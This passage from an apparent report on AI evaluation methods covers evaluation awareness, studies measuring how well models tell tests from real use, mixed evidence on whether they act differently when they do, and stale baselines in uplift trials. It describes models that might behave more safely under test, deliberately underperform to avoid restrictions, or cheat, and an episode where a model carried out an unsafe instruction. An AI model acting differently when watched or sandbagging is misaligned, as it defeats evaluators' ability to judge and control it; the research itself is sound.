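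An evaluator can narrow the range by also testing a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what it called a "railfree" version. Only the developer can provide such a version, and the developer has to keep it secure.

### When a model recognises the test

People almost always know when they are taking part in a study. A model is often not told that it is being tested, but it may be able to work this out from the wording or the artificial setting. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test could behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, deliberately do badly, or look for a way to cheat.

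Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, such as chats and programming sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, for example whether it came from a real workflow or an assessment. A transcript's score rose with the number of answers that indicated a test.

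The performance measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and each developer's newest closed model scored higher than its older ones.

The models may partly be recognising writing style rather than tests. All of them were less likely to take conversations for tests if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. The identity of the model that wrote the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Li and colleagues also point out that a model may recognise a test when asked without ever considering the question unprompted, and that it could answer dishonestly.

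It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicious episodes. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most artificial scenes may also have been the easiest to handle safely. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

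Experimental results are also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adjusting a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which could reconcile these results.

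*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Most of this evidence concerns safety, where a model has an obvious reason to behave differently when it is being tested. The same behavior can affect tests of expertise, particularly if a high score would lead to restrictions on the model. An evaluator can check for this by presenting the same tasks once as an exam and once as a customer's request, then comparing the scores. Real user requests are more convincing still, but they raise privacy problems and usually have no answer key.

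### Models and baselines that go out of date

A study of an AI system may describe an old product by the time it appears, whereas a study of physicians can remain useful for years. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every three months from December 2025. If that continued, a study published six months after its tests would describe models about a quarter as efficient as the newest ones.

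The available models can change during a study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang's data collection, and Zhang added it to the models participants could choose. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang found no significant effect on the results. Keeping the original models would have made the study more consistent but less like real use. An evaluator who adds a model should record the date and report results from before and after it separately, although this leaves less data for each period.

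Expert scores also become outdated. If experts took a test without AI in 2025 but most now use AI at work, beating their scores no longer shows that a system is better than current practice, only that it is better than unaided experts were in 2025. The evaluator can ask a new group of experts to answer some of the old questions, with and without AI, and adjust the baseline if scores have changed, but this means paying experts again, perhaps every year.

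The control arm in an uplift trial is a harder problem because ordinary internet use now includes AI. Zhang's controls had to switch off the AI summaries in Google's search results. Novices who already ask a chatbot every day are choosing between a new model and their current one, rather than between a new model and no AI.

A trial can compare a new model with both no AI and an earlier model. Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a task without AI, 45% with last year's model and 50% with the new one. The uplift from AI is then 30 percentage points, but the new model adds only 5 of them. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the 5-point figure, while a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the risk needs the 30-point figure.

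Measuring the second figure requires a much larger trial. With the usual significance test and 80% power, detecting the 30-point difference takes about 36 people in each arm, while detecting the 5-point difference takes about 1,560. The researchers would also need access to last year's model for the whole trial, and its developer may already have withdrawn it.
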